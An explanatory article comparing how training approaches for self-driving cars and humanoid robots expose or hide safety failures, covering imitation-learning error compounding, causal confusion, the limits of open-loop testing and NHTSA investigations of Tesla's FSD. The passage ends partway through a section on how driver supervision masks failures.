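# How training approaches for self-driving cars and humanoid robots differ in their safety failures

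## What are the five approaches, and what is a failure profile?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person, usually with legs, arms and hands, and intended for work in homes, warehouses and factories. Both use a policy, which is a function that turns what the machine senses into what it does next. Today the policy is usually a neural network. In a car, it takes in camera images, and perhaps radar and laser readings, and outputs a path or a steering angle. In a humanoid, it also takes in the angle of every joint, and it outputs a command to each motor.

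Developers use five main approaches to build and deploy a policy: imitation learning, modular software, simulation, remote human control and foundation-model pretraining. These are different kinds of thing, and one product can use all five, although people debating them in public tend to argue as if a company had to pick one.

Imitation learning is a training objective. The developer records people doing the task and trains the policy to reproduce their actions. In behavior cloning, the simplest form, each recorded moment becomes a pair of the situation *s*, as the sensors registered it, and the action *a* that the person took. Training adjusts the policy π to minimize the average gap between π(*s*) and *a* over all the recorded pairs, which cover only situations that the recorded people got into.

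A modular stack is an architecture that divides driving into stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), a review of the field, describes the usual order. Software first places the car on a map. A perception module then finds and classifies the objects around it and estimates their speeds, a prediction module forecasts where they will be over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Each stage passes the next a result that an engineer can read. An end-to-end system instead uses one trained network, or several trained jointly, to turn sensor input into motion. Neither architecture determines the training objective, since a single module or a whole end-to-end network can learn by imitation.

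Simulation provides both training experience and a place to test. A policy can crash there without hurting anyone, which suits reinforcement learning. In this approach, the policy tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, such as for making progress without a collision. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step method for end-to-end driving, which uses imitation to get a competent baseline and then reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases, some of them synthetic. The two can also be combined in one step. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American humanoid maker Figure AI, describes a balance controller trained entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments, to imitate over 1,000 hours of human motion.

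Remote human control can supply training data or serve as a fallback when the software gets stuck in service. In teleoperation, a person controls the machine directly from a distance, and recordings of these sessions can serve as demonstrations for imitation learning. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* describes operators who guide the company's Atlas humanoid through a virtual-reality interface while a separate controller plans its body's motion. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a lighter form called remote assistance, in which a person answers queries from the software or suggests a path while the software keeps driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, far too few to drive each car individually.

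In the last approach, pretraining, the developer starts with a model already trained on a large body of images and text, and trains it further to drive or to handle objects. If the resulting model outputs actions, engineers call it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents one such model for cars, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which joins a pretrained network of 2 billion parameters to a smaller component that produces the driving path.

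### Testing against a recording, and testing in motion

Open-loop testing scores a policy's outputs against a recording, while closed-loop testing lets those outputs change what happens next. In a tutorial on a larger Alpamayo model, NVIDIA explains the difference with a lane change. If the policy changes lanes during an open-loop replay, the vehicle in the next lane may continue along its recorded path, even if that path now runs through the car. In a closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic, that vehicle can brake or swerve, and the policy has to respond to what it does.

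The same tutorial, from August 2026, gives scores of both kinds. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, the model proposed six paths for the next 6.4 seconds, and the best of them lay on average 0.911 meters from the path the recorded car took. An earlier, smaller Alpamayo model scored 0.916 meters, half a centimeter worse. On 913 reconstructed scenes in a closed-loop simulator, where higher scores are better, the two models scored 1.50 and 1.37. That gap is nearly 10 percent, but NVIDIA's margins of error (0.13 and 0.10) overlap, so it could be noise. Whether or not the gap is real, only the closed-loop test can register collisions, because the other test measures only distance from a recorded path.

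Training can also be open-loop or closed-loop. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* points out that most training recipes for driving models are open-loop, but every car on the road drives closed-loop, where one small error can lead to another. By NVIDIA's own measurement, closed-loop reinforcement learning improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's closed-loop driving by 48.9 percent over the best version without it.

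Part of the trouble is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets. It is easy to confuse with leaving the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer means the system to work. The developer chooses the ODD and can write it down, which nobody does for a distribution shift. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Waymo opened in Austin inside a fixed area and widened it as its data came in. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes how General Motors plans to give each product its own ODD while deriving them all from one shared system. A dry, well-lit street at 30 miles an hour can satisfy every condition in the ODD and still present a situation unlike any in the training data.

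### Supervised and driverless systems

The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a person in the car watches the road and takes over when necessary. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within its ODD, and nobody has to be ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 product, and Waymo's taxis are Level 4. The level indicates who is responsible, not how capable the software is. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of European approval, relies on this distinction in the SAE standard. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the label "L2++" for supervised systems that can do nearly all the driving on a city trip.

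A supervised car's crash record reflects both the car and its driver. A driver who grabs the wheel in time prevents the crash that would have exposed the fault, and finding the fault then depends on the developer logging and investigating the takeover. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that some situations are revealed only by driving without a person, because human supervisors and simulators mask them. Waymo sells driverless rides and so has an interest in this claim, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, a driver who takes over at the first sight of roadworks ends the test before the driving policy has to handle them.

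### Surface, hide and bound

An approach's failure profile describes which failures it surfaces before deployment, which it hides, and which it leaves hard to bound. Surfacing a failure means making it visible during development, while hiding one means keeping it out of the developer's data, usually unintentionally. Bounding a failure means showing that it happens no more often than a stated rate, such as once in ten million miles.

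Bounding a failure rate takes more than a large number of miles. Tesla's dossier reports nearly 2 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in 2025, and major collision rates 40 to 69 percent lower than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It also says the company cannot currently separate its fleet data by traffic density, weather, time of day or scene complexity, and lists construction zones among the examples. Drivers may well also switch the system off before roadworks. The figures therefore put no upper limit on how often the system misreads a closed lane.

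### Cones across a lane

This section follows that case through all five approaches. A row of cones tapers across the right lane, and the car should merge left. The profiles below are mostly inferences from how each approach works, so they are expectations to test against evidence.

If the policy learned by imitation, the developer has recordings of many drivers merging left, and an open-loop test will show when the policy heads for the cones and the recorded driver did not. But competent drivers seldom end up right at the cones after a late merge, so the recordings include few examples of what happens next or how to recover. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that people respond inconsistently in unusual situations, so even those few examples may conflict. The test measures average distance from human paths, and no general formula converts that distance into a crash rate.

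With a modular stack, an engineer can look in the log for the stage that went wrong. Perception may have missed the cones, or it may have found all twelve while the planner still relied on a map that showed the lane as open. These two faults need different repairs. The stack can hide problems that involve information its interfaces can't carry. If perception passes on only a list of objects with positions and speeds, the planner gets no information that a worker is waving traffic through a gap, and the car can do the wrong thing even though every module passes its own tests. The modules' separate error rates also can't simply be combined into a rate for the car, because errors can coincide. For example, low sun may wash out the cones and the vehicle alongside at the same time.

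In a simulator, the developer can lay out the cones in ten thousand ways, at dusk, in rain, or with a van cutting in at the last moment. The developer can also watch a late merge through to its end. Waymo (2026) describes a generative simulator that can begin with a real event and continue with artificial camera and laser images. Failures stay hidden when the simulator lacks their cause, such as a flattened cone or an ambiguous gesture. The resulting difference between a machine's behavior in simulation and in the world is called the sim-to-real gap. The developer can count simulated failures exactly, but the count covers only the closures the developer thought to generate. It bounds the real failure rate only to the extent that the simulation behaves like the road and its mix of closures resembles the real mix.

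Waymo (2024) illustrates remote assistance with a construction site where the cones are oddly arranged, and the car may contact an agent to confirm which lane they are meant to close. The developer can collect and study these requests to see where the software was uncertain. But once the agent answers, the car can complete the trip normally, so trip statistics alone will not show that the software failed to read the cones. If the software is confident about the wrong lane, it sends no request. The only failure rate that can be measured here is therefore that of the car and the agent together.

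Pretraining may help with closures that the fleet has never driven past, such as one marked out with furniture. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the lanes around a burning vehicle may be physically clear but a model with general knowledge can still signal that the car should turn around. Some pretrained models also output written reasons, which NVIDIA recommends as a way to tell whether a fault began in perception, in reasoning or in the choice of action. But a model can output a sensible sentence about cones along with a bad path, and an engineer who reads only the sentence will miss the bad path. Failures are also hard to bound because a car developer who does not know what the pretraining data contained cannot easily say which closures are new to the network, or draw a fair sample of them to test.

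### What developers say their systems are made of

Real systems mix these approaches, sometimes within one component. Waymo places its foundation model between the modular and end-to-end designs. Training signals pass through the whole model, but it also outputs objects and road layout that other software can check. Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at GM, describes a similar middle approach with guardrails on the proposed path. Tesla's dossier describes a neural network that imitates good human driving. The information about Tesla's simulator comes from the trade site Teslarati's report of a talk by Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy. The contributor notes to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on an earlier NVIDIA model, mention large-scale supervised fine-tuning, or further training to match given answers. Figure AI's *Helix* covers the robot model that preceded Helix 02.

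In the table, "not stated" marks a point that the developer's description leaves open. The company may have addressed it elsewhere.

| System and date of description | Human examples | Architecture | Simulation | Remote people | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Driver, December 2025 | Manual driving, once the main source; driverless miles now far exceed it | Jointly trained parts with readable outputs; separate validation layer | Reinforcement learning and testing | Remote assistance | Vision-language model trained using Gemini |
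| Tesla FSD (Supervised), undated, online September 2026 | Imitation of human driving | End-to-end | Neural simulator; share of training not stated | Driver in the car supervises; remote role not stated | Not stated |
| GM Compound AI, Agarwal, March 2026 | Recorded trajectories; exact objective not stated | End-to-end core, readable perception outputs, guardrails | World models as an option; actual use not stated | Not stated | An option; choice of model not stated |
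| NVIDIA Alpamayo 2 Edge, November 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, on the evidence of the 2025 model | VLA from cameras to path | Closed-loop reinforcement learning | Not applicable: a model for developers | Cosmos 3 Edge |
| Figure AI Helix 02, January 2026 | Over 1,000 hours of human motion, for balance | Three tiers | Sole training ground of the balance controller | None during the demonstration, by the company's account | Vision network pretrained in simulation, in the original Helix |

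These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and they cover ingredients more than results. Figure AI gave no error rates for Helix 02 and did not say how many attempts its footage took, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. Waymo, Tesla and GM do not say how much each ingredient contributes to the final behavior, which makes it hard to trace an incident to an approach.

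The public record explains only part of one real encounter with cones. In 2021 a driverless Waymo taxi with a passenger aboard stopped at cones in the right lane. BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* reports that it later moved into the open left lane, blocked the road, and twice drove off when roadside assistance came near. Waymo said the vehicle had detected an unusual situation and sought remote guidance, and the AI Incident Database adds that the remote specialists gave incorrect guidance. These accounts are good evidence that remote assistance was partly responsible. They do not explain why the car drove away from the people sent to help it, and Waymo's December 2025 description of its software is a poor guide to what the taxi was running in 2021.

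## Why do policies that copy people drift into errors?

Behavior cloning trains a policy on situations that people got into. Once the policy is in control, it faces situations that its own earlier actions created. At first these are nearly the same as the recorded ones, but each small mistake can take the car further from anything in the recordings, as with the late merge at the cones.

To put this more exactly, let *P* be the distribution of situations that the recorded people met, and let *Q* be the distribution that the policy meets when it drives. Behavior cloning picks the policy π with the smallest average loss over *P*:

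minimize E[ℓ(π(*s*), *a*)], with *s* drawn from *P*

Here *a* is the action the person took in situation *s*. The loss ℓ can be the squared difference between the policy's steering angle and the person's. In the simplest analysis, it is 1 if the policy's action differs from the person's and 0 otherwise. But the average loss over *Q* is what matters on the road, and nobody can compute it from the recordings alone, because *Q* changes with the policy.

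### How small errors add up

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, or 600 in a minute of driving, and has a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each one. If it corrects every mistake at its next decision, it spends an average of 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 steps per minute off course.

Now suppose the policy never recovers from a mistake, because its training doesn't cover what comes after one. The chance that it is off course by step *t* is then 1 − 0.999^*t*, which adds up to an average of about 149 steps off course out of 600. The difference between the two policies grows with time. Over two minutes, or 1,200 steps, the policy that recovers spends an average of 1.2 steps off course, while the one that doesn't spends about 502. An open-loop test doesn't show this difference, because it puts both policies back on the recorded course after every decision.

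Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind. Let *J* be the expected total cost of a run of *T* steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's average error rate on situations from *P*. Then:

*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

Roughly, the policy has *T* chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε, and one mistake can spoil at most *T* steps. In the example, the extra term comes to 360 steps, which is more than 149 because the bound also has to cover a policy whose errors all fall at the start, where each one can ruin the whole minute. The bound is tight because in some problems the number of spoiled steps does grow with the square of the length.

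### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

The obvious remedy is to collect examples from *Q* as well. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed an algorithm that does this, called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts by cloning a policy from an expert's demonstrations. The cloned policy then takes control, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labeled examples to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in situations a better one would never reach.

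After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies a different bound:

*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uT*ε′ + a constant

In this formula, ε′ is the average loss of the best single policy over all the situations the successive policies visited. The quantity *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra error grows only in proportion to *T*. If a wrong action can't be undone, as when a car drives into the side of a truck, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears.

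Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always made Mario jump well before he reached an obstacle. The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against one, a position that the demonstrations never included. DAgger's early policies got stuck as well, but the expert labeled those positions, which supplied the missing examples.

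These mistakes are harmless in a game, but on a public road somebody would have to let an unfinished policy make them in traffic. Takeovers by a supervising driver are a partial substitute, since they record how a person responds to the policy's errors. However, a careful driver takes over early, so the recordings contain few examples from the last two meters before the cones.

### When the penalty shrinks and when it explodes

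Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that these bounds don't imply that copying recordings is inherently worse than learning with an expert on call. They analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss, in which the policy assigns a probability to each possible action and training raises the probability of the recorded actions.

Their proof counts whole runs instead of single steps. A policy's shortfall is at most the total reward available in a run, multiplied by the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert anywhere in that run. In the example above, that chance is about 45 percent. Training on *n* recorded runs limits that chance to an amount proportional to 1/*n*, however long the runs are. If each step can earn a fixed reward, the shortfall therefore grows in proportion to *T*, not *T*². If the total reward has a fixed cap, the shortfall doesn't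 grow with the length of the run.

This is compatible with the *T*²ε bound. Ross and Bagnell bounded the damage that a given error rate per step could do, while Foster and colleagues bounded the error that could remain after a given number of demonstrations. The second result also needs three conditions, and human drivers are unlikely to meet the first two. The network has to be able to represent the expert's policy, which it can't if a driver reacts to a siren and the network has no microphone. The expert has to act the same way every time, because if the expert varies, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. The network also has to use the same parameters at every step, which is normal practice.

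A policy that chooses among a few buttons can match the expert exactly at nearly every step, but one that outputs a steering angle will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree. The earlier results rely on the chance of an exact match, which is therefore not a useful measure of error for steering. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error in operation can exceed the error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With exponential growth, a deviation of one centimeter that increases by 1 percent at each decision would reach 3.9 meters, about the width of a lane, after 600 decisions.

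A policy that copies people can drift into errors even in a stable system, where the effects of any disturbance die away by themselves. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations don't contain enough information for a learner to tell which system it is controlling, and corrections that steady one system destabilize the other, so any simple policy that fits the demonstrations must destabilize one of the two. In a simulation of a hard case of this kind, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

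The theorem for stable systems applies to smooth policies that choose each action from the current state alone, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. It does not cover action chunking or diffusion policies, two popular methods in robotics. With action chunking, the policy outputs a short sequence of actions, and the machine carries it out before the policy responds to new readings. A diffusion policy draws its action from a learned distribution whose shape can change with the situation. In the simulation, the diffusion policy had smaller errors than ordinary cloning, and adding chunking reduced them further. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that ordinary cloning can work if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual course. But if the system may be unstable without control, errors in some cases grow exponentially under any method that learns only from the expert's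 runs.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, worked out when such remedies are enough. Chunking is enough if the system is stable without feedback from the policy, which is roughly true of a robot arm whose motor controllers hold it at the position the policy sets. Otherwise the demonstrations have to change. The developer can add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording, which push the machine off course so that the data include the corrections. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require the expert to label the learner's mistakes. A standing humanoid falls over without feedback, so chunking alone isn't guaranteed to be enough unless a separate controller keeps the robot balanced.

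| Result | Effect of a longer run | Conditions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Extra cost of up to *T*²ε | Known error rate on the recordings; recovery may be impossible |
| DAgger, Ross and colleagues | Extra cost of about *uT*ε′ | Expert labels the policy's own situations; *u* is small only if recovery is easy |
| Foster and colleagues | Shortfall proportional to *T*, or constant if total reward has a cap | Logarithmic loss; consistent expert whom the network can represent; shared parameters |
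| Simchowitz and colleagues | Exponential growth in the worst case | Continuous actions; unknown dynamics; either a simple policy or a possibly unstable system |
| Zhang and colleagues | No exponential growth | Chunking in a stable system, or disturbed demonstrations from an expert who can recover |

These results don't show which row describes a real car. The exponential result shows that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. Foster and colleagues trained a policy to copy an expert controlling a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and found that the policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. But the expert was itself a trained network, which is easier for another network to match than a person would be. The theory gives developers good reason to test for compounding errors, but it can't predict how large those errors will be.

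### Copying the wrong cue

Compounding starts with a small error, but a policy can also match people's actions almost perfectly by relying on a cue that stops working once the policy drives. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that records both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings can predict braking from the light, without using the pedestrian in front of the car. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never brake. If the dashboard were masked out, the network would have to rely on the road and would drive better.

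They called this problem causal misidentification, and researchers now usually call it causal confusion. To test it, they gave policies the previous action as an extra input. In the video game Pong, the policy with this input had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored fewer points when it played. To fix the problem, they trained a network that could act on many different subsets of its inputs, then used expert answers or trial runs to find the right subset.

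A policy can make this mistake even without a dashboard light. The 2020 paper *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* found the problem widespread in policies that receive a history of recent observations. Such a policy can infer the previous action from that history and repeat it. At ten decisions a second, a human driver's next action is nearly always close to the last one, so repetition scores well on recordings. It fails when the driver would have done something new, such as starting to brake.

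The best-known driving example is a car that stops and won't start again. Codevilla, López and colleagues named this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). In recordings, a stopped car is almost always still stopped a moment later, for example at a red light, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. Once the car has stopped, its own low speed biases the policy toward staying stopped, even after the light turns green.

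The researchers measured inertia failures in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where a program provided the driving demonstrations. A trip counted as an inertia failure if the car sat still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as the training data increased. In most conditions, 10 hours of demonstrations produced better results than 100, because the extra hours contained too much of the same driving. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image gave it visual cues about when to move, which raised the success rate but did not eliminate the problem.

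Chance during training also affected the results. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. One had more collisions with other vehicles, while the other often stopped for no good reason. Test results for one trained network may therefore not apply to the next, even if the developer changes nothing on purpose.

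These experiments are old, and their networks were far smaller than those in current cars. Later work reduced the inertia problem but did not eliminate it. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a network with a separate internal signal, trained to predict whether the car should stop or go. A few failures remained at traffic lights. The problem was less persistent in busy traffic, where other vehicles' movement could prompt the stalled car to start. No public data show how often the problem affects cars on the road today.

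### Harmless and dangerous deviations

The loss itself could cause errors even if a policy never left familiar situations and relied on all the right cues. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses emergency braking as an example. If the car ahead brakes hard and the recorded driver stops 1.5 meters behind it, a planned path that stops two meters earlier is safe, but one that stops two meters later ends in a collision. The squared error is 4 in both cases, so training discourages both equally.

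Overtaking poses a similar problem. The loss measures how far a path is from the one the human drove, but safety usually depends on its distance from something else, such as the other car or the lane edge. A path can stay within a few tens of centimeters of the human's and still leave the lane or clip the other car, while one that leaves more room than the human did may get a larger penalty.

### How far open-loop scores mislead

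An experiment by Wang and colleagues, whose figures de Haan and colleagues reproduce, gives the clearest evidence that a policy with a better open-loop score can drive worse. It compared two policies with identical architecture in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one of which also received the car's recent path as input. That policy was better at predicting the actions in held-out demonstrations, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving, however, it averaged 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied widely (±5.72 and ±2.55), so the twofold difference is only a rough estimate, but the policy had the worse average on every driving measure in the table.

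*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern as typical of causally confused policies, which have low open-loop loss but perform poorly in closed loop.

More recent benchmarks try to improve open-loop testing without requiring full simulation. One of them, NAVSIM, starts from recorded scenes and simulates the policy's planned path over four seconds, but other road users do not react to it. Its overall score is a collision score multiplied by a score for staying on the drivable surface and by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, so a smooth ride can't offset a crash that is the car's fault. Shang and colleagues list a score of 93.0 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions for a small network that received only the car's own state, with no camera images. UniAD, a well-known camera-based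 system, scored 97.8. Because the gap is so small, the collision score is a weak measure of how well a car responds to what is in front of it. The network without camera images did much worse than UniAD at staying on the drivable surface, scoring 77.3 against 91.9.

On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, UniAD completed 16.36 percent of the routes in time and without a violation. This is weaker evidence than the Grand Theft Auto result, because the two benchmarks differ in their scenes and training data as well as in whether the policy's actions have consequences. But *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still lists the mismatch between offline measures and driving performance among the field's main training difficulties.

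### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning after imitation addresses several of these weaknesses in principle. In a closed-loop simulator, the policy trains on situations that its own actions have caused, and the reward can penalize a late stop much more than an early one. Some methods, such as DriveDPO, do only part of this. DriveDPO uses simulated outcomes to separate safe paths from unsafe ones, but the policy never drives through a long sequence of its own mistakes during training.

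Shang and colleagues trained a policy to choose among 8,192 candidate paths derived from human driving. In the first stage of training, a path gets a high target probability if it is close to the human path and has a high NAVSIM score. The second stage uses direct preference optimization, a method from language model training. It samples 1,024 paths from the policy and takes the best as the preferred example. The rejected example is the path closest to the human one among those with a safety score below a threshold. Training then makes the preferred path more likely relative to the rejected one. This targets the unsafe paths that ordinary imitation penalizes least because they are close to the human path.

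| Training in *DriveDPO* | Overall NAVSIM score | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on drivable surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82.5 | 97.6 | 91.2 |
| Rule-based scores only | 87.2 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Imitation and rule-based scores | 88.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| The same, then preference tuning | 90.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 |

Recorded human driving scores 94.8. Adding the rule-based scores produced most of the improvement over imitation, and preference tuning added only the last 1.2 points. The policy trained without human examples made more progress along its route than the imitation-only policy but did worse on collisions, so copying people evidently added some caution that the rules did not.

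These gains should be discounted somewhat because the same score was used to train the policy and to judge it. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula can't capture every risk. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, their system completed 30.62 percent of the routes, against 30.00 percent for an earlier system called TCP, a lead of little more than one route out of 220. They did not report a Bench2Drive result without preference tuning, so the effect of that step on closed-loop driving is unknown.

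In 2026, NVIDIA reported a 48.9 percent improvement in Alpamayo 2 Edge's simulated driving from training that does let the policy's actions play out. This is a much larger effect than DriveDPO's, but NVIDIA was measuring its own product, and the two scores are on different scales. Neither result measures crash rates on real roads.

### What recordings can and can't reveal

Recordings work well for finding mistakes that a policy makes from an ordinary position, such as heading for the cones where human drivers merged, and a developer can check millions of such moments without putting a car on the road. But an average score can still hide failures in rare cases. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their policy reacted better to vehicles whose model and color were common in its training data, a weakness that would barely affect an overall score.

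Testing on recordings mainly misses mistakes that follow from earlier mistakes. It also misses shortcuts like the brake light, which can even improve the score. This makes the crash rate hard to bound. An error rate of 0.001 per decision could mean 0.6 steps off course in a minute if the car always recovers at once, or as many as 360 under Ross and Bagnell's bound. With a continuous steering angle, a developer doesn't even have a meaningful rate of exact matches to start from. To narrow that range, the developer has to measure how the policy recovers from its own errors, which recordings of good human drivers don't show.

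## What have investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance system shown?

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) has the largest public field record of any end-to-end system trained on human driving. Owners had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with it by February 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Its failures can help show whether the weaknesses of imitation learning appear outside games and simulators. But Tesla has disclosed only part of how it trains the system, which makes it harder to trace a failure back to the training.

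Tesla told European regulators that its system learns to obey signals and keep a safe distance by imitating good human drivers. That description leaves out how Tesla decides which drivers are good and how many training examples come from drivers taking over from the system.

Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former data labelers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. Hundreds of workers in Utah mark good and bad driving in video from customers' cars and pass problems on to engineers. Four former employees said new projects often began with a news report or social media post about a mistake. In one case, sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch had blinded a camera. Before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, labelers spent months annotating video of the local streets, so good driving there is weak evidence of how well the system drives in other cities. Tesla did not answer Reuters'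 questions.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened investigation PE24031 into Tesla's system in October 2024 after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. Automakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed or injured someone or left a vehicle needing a tow. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this step typically precedes a recall, and the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

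NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the investigation, counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA was examining six more crashes for a possible connection, according to Just Auto.

The investigation is mainly about missing or late warnings to drivers when the cameras couldn't see well enough. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognize poor camera visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

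The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its report on June 27, 2024, and started developing an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

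The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labeling had kept it from consistently identifying and analyzing crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. These appear to be labels on crash records, not the labels Tesla uses for training. A search for FSD crashes may miss a crash that is in the company's data but lacks the right label.

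On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), while the analysis was still open and the count was still nine. Several concern the threshold at which the detection system decides that visibility is too poor. A low threshold produces false alarms and needless braking, while a high one causes the system to miss real fog. Owners notice needless braking, but a missed detection may have no visible effect until the car encounters an obstacle in the fog. Efforts to reduce false alarms could therefore make the more dangerous error more common without anyone noticing. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had seen such a tradeoff, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training data contained.

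### Red lights and wrong-way driving

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, PE25012, which covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The incidents fall into three main types.

| Alleged violation | Automakers' crash reports | Complaints | Media reports |
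|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some reports involve more than one violation, so the rows overlap. Four of the six red-light crashes caused injuries. In at least some incidents, the car apparently stopped completely at a red light, then drove into the intersection while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there.

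By December 3, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports that might be related, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The Associated Press described this as a rise from 58 incidents to 62 complaints in Ott (2026), *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, but the October total of 58 also included crash and media reports. Complaints alone had risen from 44 to 62 in two months. Publicity about the investigation may explain some of that increase, since people are more likely to report a problem they have just read about.

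These counts can't be turned into a failure rate, because NHTSA's reporting order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drove, and a driver who stops the car just before it runs a red light may never file a complaint.

### How supervision masks failure

Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and each error causes a crash unless the driver intervenes. A driver who catches 99 percent of them leaves one crash per 100,000 miles. If the driver catches 95 percent, there is one crash per 20,000 miles, five times as many, with no change in the software. If *e* is the number of dangerous errors per mile and *c* is the share that the driver catches, then:

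crashes per mile = *e* × (1 − *c*)

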